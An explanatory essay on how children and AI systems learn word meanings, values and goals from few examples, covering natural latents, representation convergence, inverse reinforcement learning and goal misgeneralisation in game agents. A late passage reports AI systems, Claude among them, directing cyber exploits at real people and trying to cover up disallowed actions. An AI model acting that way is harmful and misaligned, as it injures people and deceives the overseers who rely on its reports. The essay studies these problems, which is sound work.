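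The ability extends somewhat beyond the practice tasks. Minnow never trained Llama to write definitions, but GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's definitions 39% of the time and the original's 29%. Minnow training didn't always help, though. For invented concepts that blend two familiar things, such as a cello and a bagpipe, the version of Llama already trained to follow instructions wrote worse example sentences after Minnow training. GPT-4o preferred the sentences it wrote after the training 36% of the time and those it wrote before 52%.

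Practice inside the prompt seems a weak substitute for this kind of training, at least on harder tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), a model read a long sequence of words generated by a random walk on a hidden grid, followed by three examples of a rule that depended on the grid. After three rounds of this, all with the same grid layout, the model was still poor at applying the rule to a new case.

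## Are the concepts already in place before the word arrives?

Meta-learning prepares a network for new words by giving it practice at learning words. Children may be prepared in another way, by already having the concepts. A toddler who has seen dozens of teddy bears may have a concept of them before anyone names one, so the first labeled example only has to show which concept the word goes with.

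Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, argue that something like this must be true. John Wentworth and David Lorell want to translate between the concepts inside neural networks and those of people, and they treat children's word learning as a clue to which concepts can be translated. With a last step that they develop in later work, the argument runs as follows:

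1. Children learn roughly what a new word means from a handful of examples, sometimes from one.
2. A handful of examples carries little information.
3. So only a small set of concepts can be live candidates for a word's meaning.
4. People mostly understand each other, so they must have arrived at much the same set.
5. If the structure of the world led people to these concepts, it may lead other learners to them too, including AI systems.

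### Counting the rules for an image

Suppose a child sees an image of a million bits at one moment, and a word could stand for any yes/no rule about such images. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images, so, counting as in the toy world of round, red, large and wooden things, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. If the child finds all of them equally plausible, finding the right one takes 2^1,000,000 yes/no labels. That number has about 301,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

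The first step of the argument slightly overstates how well children learn words. They often forget new words within minutes and take years to refine the meanings of others. But even a rough meaning requires much of the information that an exact one does. A rule that is wrong about one image in ten takes more than half as many bits to specify as the exact rule.

The second step is weaker, because an example contains more than a yes or a no. The speaker has chosen what to name, looks at it, and may add a contrast such as "not the red one". The image itself contains a million bits. If three such images were the child's only evidence, the child could reach at most about 2^3,000,000 different conclusions. This is a tiny fraction of all the rules, so children must have very strong biases that exclude nearly all of them. But the number is still enormous, so the calculation doesn't show that the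 candidates are few.

A few examples can also teach several words at once. *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples* (Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner who hears words for all the features of each object. With three objects, there are seven ways for a feature to be present in at least one of them, so the learner can tell seven feature words apart. Seven features combine in 2^7 = 128 ways, each of which could be a new concept. Four objects give 15 features and 32,768 combinations. Sucholutsky and colleagues propose that people can learn this way and have designed an experiment to find the limits.

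A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post objected to the third step, arguing that the set of candidates could be immense as long as children and adults find the same ones likely. Suppose Bob has to tell Alice where in the galaxy he is, using very few words. If both come from Earth, "the moon" is enough, even though Bob could have described any other point in the galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell accepted this and amended their claim to say that the set of concepts with a significant prior probability must be small.

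This brings the argument close to Xu and Tenenbaum's model, where the prior largely determines what a learner infers from one example. Suppose a child spreads half the probability evenly over 1,000 familiar concepts and the other half evenly over a trillion odd ones. Picking out a particular familiar concept then takes about 11 bits of evidence, and picking out a particular odd one takes about 41. The child can still learn an odd concept, but needs more examples or an explanation.

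### When two minds have the same concept

The fourth step requires knowing what it means for two people to share a concept. Quine's problem comes up again here, because two people could make identical predictions about the world while thinking about it in quite different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts would still carry over from one person to the other.

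A *latent* is a variable that a model infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that can be observed, and Λ a latent. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

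If a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two well-separated portions, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing about the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion from those in the other, which is mediation. Both conditions hold very closely here, though not exactly.

Suppose Alice has a natural latent and Bob explains the same two parts with a latent that satisfies mediation but may not be natural. If we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ become independent, yet both still give the same value for Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so Alice's latent must be constant whenever Bob's is. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can therefore work out Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, anyone who knows Alice's can work out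 Bob's too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can count on her latent being translatable *only* if it is natural. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is translatable in both cases only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately when the two conditions hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Whichever side came up more often in the first batch almost certainly did so in the second. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Since the flips are independent given the coin's bias, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

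The proof relies on three assumptions about Alice and Bob:

- They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each one's latent fully explains how the two parts are related.

Wentworth is usually willing to assume that different minds agree about which things are near each other in space and time, which would give them a common way to divide up the world. The first assumption, that the two agents make the same predictions, is harder to accept for a toddler and a parent, or for a person and an AI system that predicts much better than any person. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the predictions to match exactly.

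A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always share some quantity and are independent once you know it. The theorem doesn't show that dogs, cups or any other things people name meet these conditions.

### Two clusterings of iris flowers

Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post includes a small test on a classic dataset, which records the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 iris flowers. They ran a standard clustering algorithm on it twice from different starting points, without giving it any names for the flowers, and called the results Alice and Bob. They wanted to see whether Alice's clusters would match Bob's.

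The test used a weaker form of redundancy, which also appears in a March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents*. Leaving out any one part must not lose information about the latent, but each part alone doesn't have to be enough to work it out. Here, you should still be able to tell a flower's cluster after ignoring any one of its measurements.

The table shows how the theoretical limit on disagreement compares with what they measured, in bits.

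| | Alice's label, if you know Bob's | Bob's label, if you know Alice's |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost by ignoring each measurement in turn, added up | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about both labels when all measurements are known | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Predicted limit on the remaining uncertainty | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Measured remaining uncertainty | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Uncertainty if you don't know the other label | 1.570 | 1.571 |

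Knowing one label therefore removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other. A learner who already has clusters like these needs only about one labelled flower per cluster to learn the names.

This is a nice illustration, but Alice and Bob used the same algorithm and the same four measurements, and differed only in where they started. The mediation condition held automatically because this kind of model assumes that the measurements are independent within a cluster. The predicted limit also does not account for slight differences between the two models' predictions about new flowers. Wentworth and Lorell say that cluster labels are far too simple to represent the meanings of most everyday words.

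Learning a name from one example was also easy because the clusters hardly overlapped. Concepts such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all apply to the same Dalmatian, so a child who already has all three still needs a preference among them to learn what "fep" means from one example.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a richer model for solid objects. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so you can work out the shape from any single moment. All its particles move together, so you can largely work out its path from any one of them. Nouns such as "teacup" might then name clusters of similar shapes, and phrases such as "free fall" might name clusters of similar paths. That would fit the shape bias well, but the two conditions alone don't explain why children extend nouns by shape more than by colour, because a teacup also keeps its colour as it moves and shows it on almost any part. Wentworth and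 Lorell also don't specify which features a learner would use to judge that two shapes are similar, which they call probably the biggest gap in the model.

### Do people share the same candidates?

Languages divide up the world in different ways. Russian speakers have no single everyday word for blue and use *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* for fitting things tightly together, such as putting a ring on a finger or a book into a close-fitting case. English speakers say "on" for the ring and "in" for the book. In Spanish, *frasco* can refer to a perfume bottle or a jam jar.

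These differences would be hard to explain if each child arrived at exactly one set of concepts before learning any words. But English speakers easily understand the idea of a tight fit, even though they have no common verb for it. Another commenter on the post distinguished the concepts people have from the smaller set they can communicate and the still smaller set that currently have words. Children may well start with more candidate concepts than their language uses, and learn from the words around them which ones are worth considering.

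Wentworth and Lorell write that a child must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings "before hearing the word at all". This can be true of each new word even if it isn't true of language as a whole, because a two-year-old who hears "dax" has already heard hundreds of other words, which are evidence about what words tend to mean. In Smith and colleagues' study, for example, toddlers began to extend new names by shape only after hearing names for sets of similarly shaped objects.

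People might also share concepts partly because they need to talk to each other. The commenter who raised the point about priors suggested that people may describe the world from a neutral, third-person viewpoint largely because this lets them communicate. A learner that only had to predict its own observations might organise them quite differently.

The researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that concepts usually come before words, but doubts that we can characterise them without describing how the human brain learns. He points out that "behind" depends on somebody's viewpoint, "contaminate" on what somebody wants to keep clean, and "climbing the corporate ladder" on a talent for analogy. Wentworth thinks that another kind of mind could still have a concept like "behind", but accepts more of the objection for "contaminate" and other words that involve human values. An alien mind might need such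 concepts to predict people, but it would probably have to model much of how people learn. The argument is therefore most convincing for solid objects, and most of the evidence about children also concerns them.

### Would an AI system share them?

The last step relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth's proposal that many kinds of mind will learn to use similar concepts. The critique *Abstractions are not Natural* describes these concepts as fairly simple summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction. Natural latents are one attempt to make the idea precise.

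In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner separated the hypothesis from the mathematics Wentworth had used to describe it; minds could converge on similar concepts even if that mathematics described those concepts badly. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support and doubted that the approach was a good way to test the hypothesis. Wentworth largely agreed about the missing support and admitted he had made one of the claims too strongly.

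Nate Soares had hoped for a similar theory and spent a long time questioning Wentworth about an early version. One theorem required infinitely many variables. Soares objected that it couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Another theorem assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which was a large part of what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed this was a big gap.

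The 2025 theorem avoids the first problem, since it needs only two observable parts and gives explicit limits on the errors. It doesn't resolve Soares's broader worry. If we relax the conditions enough to include windows, there may be a great many natural concepts, and which ones a mind uses may depend on its design, training and goals. Two minds could then translate each other's concepts and still make different first guesses about what a word means.

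Neural networks provide more direct evidence. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even when some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Most of the debate since has been about how to measure convergence.

To compute one measure, *neighbour overlap*, a researcher gives two models the same items and lists, for each item, the others whose embeddings are closest to it in each model. The score is higher when the models' lists share more items. If both models place "wolf" and "fox" nearest to "dog", they agree on its neighbours, even if one places them much closer than the other does. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items.

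In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, which leaves only chance similarity. After the correction, the apparent convergence in how models arrange items overall largely disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still agreed substantially on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

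The negative half of that result may not hold. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many pairs of layers. They conclude that convergence in overall arrangement is still an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what the positive half means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. Since neighbour overlap survived a correction for chance, spurious matches are unlikely to explain all of it. A more serious limitation is that two models can agree on the items a researcher happens to test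 and differ on others, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out. Many of these models also learned from pictures that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so they may partly be converging on human interests rather than the structure of the world.

Agreement about which things are similar would help a learner infer a word's meaning from one example, but wouldn't fully determine it. Two learners who see a labelled Dalmatian and agree on what is most similar to it will extend the word to the same things first. They may still stop at different points, as the people and models in Tür and colleagues' study did, because agreeing on what is most similar doesn't determine where the category ends.

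Human-like representations seem to help models learn from few examples, though other kinds can work too. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 computer vision models and found that those whose representations matched people's most or least closely tended to learn better from a few examples than those in between. They concluded that matching people is often sufficient for learning efficiently but not necessary. So a model's success with a few examples doesn't show that it has the same concepts as the person who chose them.

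## Can value words be learned as object names are?

Most of the evidence so far concerns names for things that a speaker can hold up or point at. Words like "fair", "harm" and "good" don't name such things. If an adult watches two children divide a cake and says "That's fair," the word doesn't refer to an object in the room, and shape won't help the children recognise the next fair division. Adults also disagree about what these words cover, so a child who copies one adult's use may contradict another's.

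### Words nobody can point at

In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (1998), Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues measured how much a scene reveals about a word. They tested adults, who already had the concepts, so that any failure would come from a lack of information. In the first experiment, 84 students watched silent videos of mothers playing with toddlers. A beep marked each time the mother said a particular common noun or verb, and after six beeps the students made a final guess at the word.

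They identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Nobody identified "know", "think", "like" or "love". For 18 of the 24 verbs, the most common final guess was wrong, and as people saw more scenes they increasingly guessed "look", which fits almost anything a mother and toddler do together.

Other students rated how easily each word brought an image to mind. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, it made no difference whether a word was a noun or a verb. "Fair" is hard to picture, like "think", so it should also be hard to learn from scenes.

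The researchers then gave 120 new students different kinds of evidence about 24 common verbs.

| Evidence about the verb | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent scenes | 7.7% |
| A list of the nouns in each sentence | 16.5% |
| Scenes and nouns | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense in place of the nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Sentences with nonsense in place of the verb only | 75% |
| The same sentences and the scenes | 90.4% |

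Sentences full of nonsense words helped more than watching what happened, because a verb's grammar reflects its meaning. A verb like "throw" needs someone who throws and something thrown. A verb like "think" can take a whole statement, as in "I think that the dog is hungry", so a new verb in that position probably describes a thought or something similar. Students using grammar alone identified six verbs about seeing, wanting and thinking 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the other verbs.

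Grammar should also help with value words, but only up to a point. "It's dax that she got two" suggests that "dax" expresses a judgement about a situation, but it could still mean "fair", "unfair", "strange" or "lucky". Gillette and colleagues note that no "hot" or "cold" syntax distinguishes "burn" from "freeze", and none distinguishes "fair" from "unfair" either. To learn that difference, a child needs to know which situations people approve of.

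### Learning a rule from its violations

Children get some of this evidence when adults object to what somebody has done. Suppose a child hears that Sam broke a rule by dropping a wrapper in the park. The rule might forbid dropping litter, or it might require people to keep the park free of litter, in which case walking past somebody else's wrapper also breaks it. Philosophers and psychologists call the first kind of rule *act-based* and the second *consequence-based*.

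Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people choose between such rules by the size principle, just as they choose between "Dalmatian" and "dog". Everything that breaks the act-based rule also breaks the consequence-based one, so if somebody causes the outcome in every example, the examples favour the narrower, act-based rule. In their experiments, participants who saw only such examples applied the rule to other acts but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Participants extended the rule to failures only if the examples included some.

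A single violation was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. The size principle can't easily explain this by itself. If the consequence-based rule forbids twice as many things, one violation favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for three. People who settle on the act-based rule after one example probably favoured it before seeing the example.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) tested whether people could learn such an expectation. In one study, participants learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules and then saw a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In another, learning three consequence-based rules shifted this expectation more than learning one. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents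 were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

This is an overhypothesis about rules, like the toddlers' overhypothesis that objects with the same name have the same shape. The studies show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule. They don't show that the original expectation came from experience, because people might also be able to revise an innate expectation.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (*Rational learners and parochial norms*, 2023) tested the size principle more directly by asking who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided in most conditions into two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The adults learned that four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were breaking a rule, and then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking it too.

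If only 20% of the islanders belong to that group, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four violators to come from it unless the rule applied only to that group. The table compares the adults' answers with the narrow rule's probability under the size principle, assuming that each violator is drawn independently and that both rules are equally plausible beforehand.

| Group's share of the islanders | Probability of the narrow rule | Adults applied the rule only to that group | Adults applied it to everyone |
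|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 94% | 45% | 37% |
| 80% | 71% | 43% | 44% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the calculation implied. Partington and colleagues likewise found that people inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds used the proportions, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to both groups whatever they saw. Xu and Tenenbaum's three- and four-year-olds already narrowed word meanings in this way, so a child who can do this with words apparently won't necessarily do it with rules.

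These learners also already knew what it meant to do something, to allow something and to break a rule. They only had to work out how far the rule extended, so the experiments can't show how a child acquires the concept of wrongness.

Unlike an arbitrary rule about ribbons, moral rules are supposed to have reasons. A blog post responding to *Learning social rules* (Nichols and colleagues, 2016) accepts that narrow generalisation makes sense for arbitrary rules, but argues that people who understand a rule's purpose can ask whether an exception serves it. For example, giving men but not women the right to vote serves no reasonable purpose of voting rights, but a learner who only matches examples can't notice this.

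The philosopher Joshua May raises a related problem in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). The learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society call a violation, which may be a poor guide to what is wrong. Many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a learner who strongly expects rules to be act-based would miss them.

### Do shared concepts have to come first?

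In the cases so far, the learner and the teacher have at least agreed about what happened. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that we can't assume this agreement with an AI system, and that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can try to share values. They mention an image classifier that had learned to use the label "wolf" for snow in the background. Asking such a system to protect wolves would do little to protect them, because it would look for snow instead.

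Another of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may then struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice. Lacking the concept of volume can therefore lead to the wrong decision. But the child and the adult may both want everyone to have the same amount, in which case they share the value before they share the concept. The example supports the claim that people need shared concepts to *apply* a value in the same way, which is weaker than saying that concepts must always come first.

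A mistake about someone's concepts can also lead to a mistake about their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) gives an example using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A small simulated world has two goals, one of which a person can reach only by noticing certain notches. Someone who overlooks the notches will head for the other goal, and a learner that assumes they see everything will conclude that they prefer it. A learner that considers both what the person wants and how they see the world can allow for the possibility that they missed the notches.

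More recently, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends the same order as a practical matter, but accepts that current training methods work where people and systems already represent the situation in similar ways. This version of the claim seems better because it requires agreement only on the concepts that matter for the decision at hand.

### Which acts are alike?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner benefits from seeing the same similarities between actions as people do. In one of their examples, a robot that steals candy and receives a penalty should conclude that other kinds of theft are bad too, without having to try them.

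In their mathematical model, the learner predicts an action's value from its similarity to actions that people have already scored. In the simplest case, with one scored action and no noise, the prediction is

predicted value = similarity × score

Suppose two learners are each given one example, that stealing candy scores −2. The first judges stealing a purse to be 0.9 similar to stealing candy, so it predicts a score of −1.8. The second classes candy as food and purses as luggage, so it might put the similarity at 0.1 and predict −0.2, which is almost neutral. Wynn and colleagues' analysis suggests that, with more examples, accurately judging how new actions resemble scored ones matters more than accurately judging how the scored ones resemble each other.

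The researchers collected people's moral ratings of 50 written descriptions of actions, and similarity judgements from people and several language models. They gave each learning agent a fixed set of similarities. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's rating of it. Agents with more human-like similarities learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they hadn't tried. The researchers found the same pattern for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

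Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the image models least like people could also learn well from a few examples. This may not be true of learning values. Wynn and colleagues argue that human values are more closely tied to how people see things than image classification is.

However, people may judge two thefts to be similar partly because they consider both wrong. If so, an agent given human similarity judgments needs less feedback because those judgments already contain some information about human values. The method would still be useful in practice, but its success would be weaker evidence that a value-free understanding of the world makes values easy to learn. A thousand rounds of feedback is also far more than one example.

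### Do people agree on what the words cover?

A few examples could pick out a value if that value rested on a compact principle that people already shared. *Resource-Rational Contractualism* proposes something like this, treating both moral rules and reasoning about consequences as shortcuts for finding arrangements that benefit everyone involved. There is some evidence that one question can replace many rules. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, people judged whether it was acceptable for someone to use a new kind of fishing hook that would cause harm if too many people used it. A model based on asking "What if everyone did that?" predicted their judgements better than one in which people inferred a norm from how many others were interested in using the hook.

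Language models also have the advantage of being trained on a vast number of sentences containing "fair". Gillette and colleagues' results suggest that sentences are much better evidence of an abstract word's meaning than scenes are. A few examples might then only need to identify which concept the teacher means, out of those the model has already learned. But the models in Wynn and colleagues' study differed in how closely their similarity judgements matched people's, so we can't assume that every model has the same concept.

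People themselves often disagree about moral choices. In four experiments reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, between 50% and 55% of participants chose the option with the better balance of costs and benefits in their first dilemma, and the rest followed a moral rule. People who then saw cost–benefit reasoning lead to good outcomes changed their approach more than people who saw following rules lead to good outcomes. The researchers suggest this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas different dilemmas involve different rules. If a value is a collection of rules, a few examples may teach only some of the rules.

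Cultures also differ in who a value protects. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from villagers. A learner who saw only thefts within the group would not discover that the rule did not cover villagers.

People who agree on ordinary cases may still disagree about unusual ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, though roller skates are debatable. As Decision Science News recounts, Lon Fuller replied by asking about a wartime truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but keeping it out may not serve the rule's purpose.

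What counts as a central case can change too. American attitudes towards gay people have changed rapidly over a few decades, and May argues that many people changed their minds because they loved a gay relative or friend and noticed inconsistencies in their principles. A learner that had accurately copied how the majority used "wrong" before then would have had no reason to change with them.

A few examples can therefore probably show a competent speaker which value someone means, but they can't settle how to apply it where competent speakers disagree.

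### Understanding a value and adopting it

Someone can know which foods are kosher without keeping kosher. Similarly, a learner could use "fair" correctly in every case and have no interest in being fair. Object names don't raise this problem, because knowing what "cup" means doesn't commit anyone to doing anything about cups.

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols argues that when people represent a rule in a certain basic way, they are automatically motivated to follow it. This would help explain why parents can often get a child to follow a rule just by stating it. But even if Nichols is right about people, that gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine.

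In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the agents pursued what people valued because the researchers rewarded them for it. Representing the similarities between actions as people do only helped the agents predict the reward. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every score, agents with the same representations would have learned to seek out harmful actions just as efficiently.

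## Which goal does an AI system take from a few demonstrations?

A household robot watches a person take a cup out of the sink and put it on the table. The cup was the only thing in the sink, and the table already had a plate and a spoon on it. Even if the robot recognises cups, sinks and tables perfectly, it can't tell what the person was trying to achieve. The person may have wanted a cup on the table, an empty sink or a fully laid table, or may have been showing the robot a movement to copy.

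All four goals fit the demonstration, and they lead to different actions only when something in the kitchen changes.

| New situation | A cup on the table | An empty sink | A laid table | Copy the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sink holds only a pan, and the table is already laid | Does nothing | Takes out the pan | Does nothing | Moves the pan to the table |
| The cup is in the sink, but the table is now a metre further away | Puts the cup on the table | Puts the cup anywhere outside the sink | Puts the cup on the table | Drops the cup on the floor |
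| The cup is in the cupboard, the sink is empty, and the table has no plate | Fetches the cup | Does nothing | Fetches the cup and a plate | Moves an empty hand from sink to table |

Each goal leads to different behaviour in the last situation, so watching the robot there once would show which of the four it had learned. A hundred more demonstrations in the original kitchen would still fit all four goals.

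### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers often describe a goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives every action zero. With that function, every action ties for best, whether it is carrying the cup to the table or smashing it.

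Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Observing the best behaviour in enough different environments can remove much of the rest, as in the table. But this works only if the person always takes the best action for their goal, and people often don't.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer from someone who makes mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation:

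p(R) = π

The learner sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Here are four pairs that fit the person who moved the cup:

- The person wants the cup on the table and plans well.
- The person wants the cup to stay in the sink, but always does the opposite of what would achieve their goals.
- The person wants nothing and carries cups out of habit.
- The person wants only to make exactly these movements.

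Any reward function fits the observed behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

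1. A program that produces p and R needs only a little more code to produce the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The pair "no wants, fixed habits" is little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic account of what people want and how they go wrong needs further detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. It is therefore probably longer.
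4. Reversing every reward and making the planner do the opposite takes very little extra code. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the realistic one.

The last step works because the two reversals cancel. If −p treats any reward as p would treat the negative of that reward, then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the realistic pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a more ordinary language, where the operations in the argument are short. They offer the third step only as a conjecture. The fourth step is more secure, and it is worrying enough by itself, because a robot that inferred the opposite of what someone wants would work against them.

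Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people work out each other's goals all the time. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others tend to want and what counts as acting sensibly. For example, assuming that people usually succeed at easy tasks makes it implausible that the person wanted the cup to stay in the sink. They argue that a learner can't get such assumptions from behaviour alone.

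An AI system can also infer the wrong goal if it makes a poor assumption about how people choose. Many methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors, so if someone forgets the spoon every morning, a system using such a method may conclude that they don't want a spoon.

A language model can draw on more than behaviour because it has also learned from many explanations of why people do things. This is a good reason to expect that it won't confuse people's goals with their opposites. The theorem still holds, since treating those explanations as mostly true is another assumption about people. But the cup example is probably the more practical problem for such a model, because even a learner with sensible assumptions about people has several sensible goals to choose from.

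### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In a well-known machine learning story, a neural network is trained to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls this an "old fable". The story's origin is doubtful, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence that the problem occurs.

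Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced a similar mistake in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles and received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

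This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In new situations, a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agent could still get past the obstacles in the new levels, so its skills had carried over, but it was not pursuing the intended goal.

The researchers faced a similar problem because they had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the tall wall at the end of the level. Further experiments supported the first explanation.

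More levels of the same kind would not have helped the agent, but putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved its results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to collect keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

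A maze experiment was more like the tests of children's shape bias. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied on colour more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in other small maze agents, whose choices usually depended more on shape than on colour. They trained each agent to find one object, such as a red cross, then tested which of two objects it reached first. The training did not determine this choice, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of other pairs. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so neither shows that agents in general prefer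 shape or colour.

Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. The agents kept preferences from the first goal after training on the second, and if the goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then black crosses would value crosses more strongly, but would value black less than if it had not learned about crosses first. Two agents can therefore learn different goals from the same training because of what they learned earlier, much as the words a child already knows affect how the child interprets a new one.

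*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the known examples of goal misgeneralisation are mild and many involve very simple systems. It argues that any current language model could explain why an agent shouldn't collect keys and ignore chests. That is probably true, but a system that can explain the intended goal may still not pursue it.

Current systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents show that understanding what people want is not enough to prevent misbehaviour, though they don't show that the systems had learned a wrong goal.

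### Language models and ambiguous examples

The examples used for in-context learning can be just as ambiguous. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, the examples were eight positive film reviews labelled "1" and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled "0". The label could depend on whether the review was positive or on whether it was about a film or a restaurant. The models then had to label reviews for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

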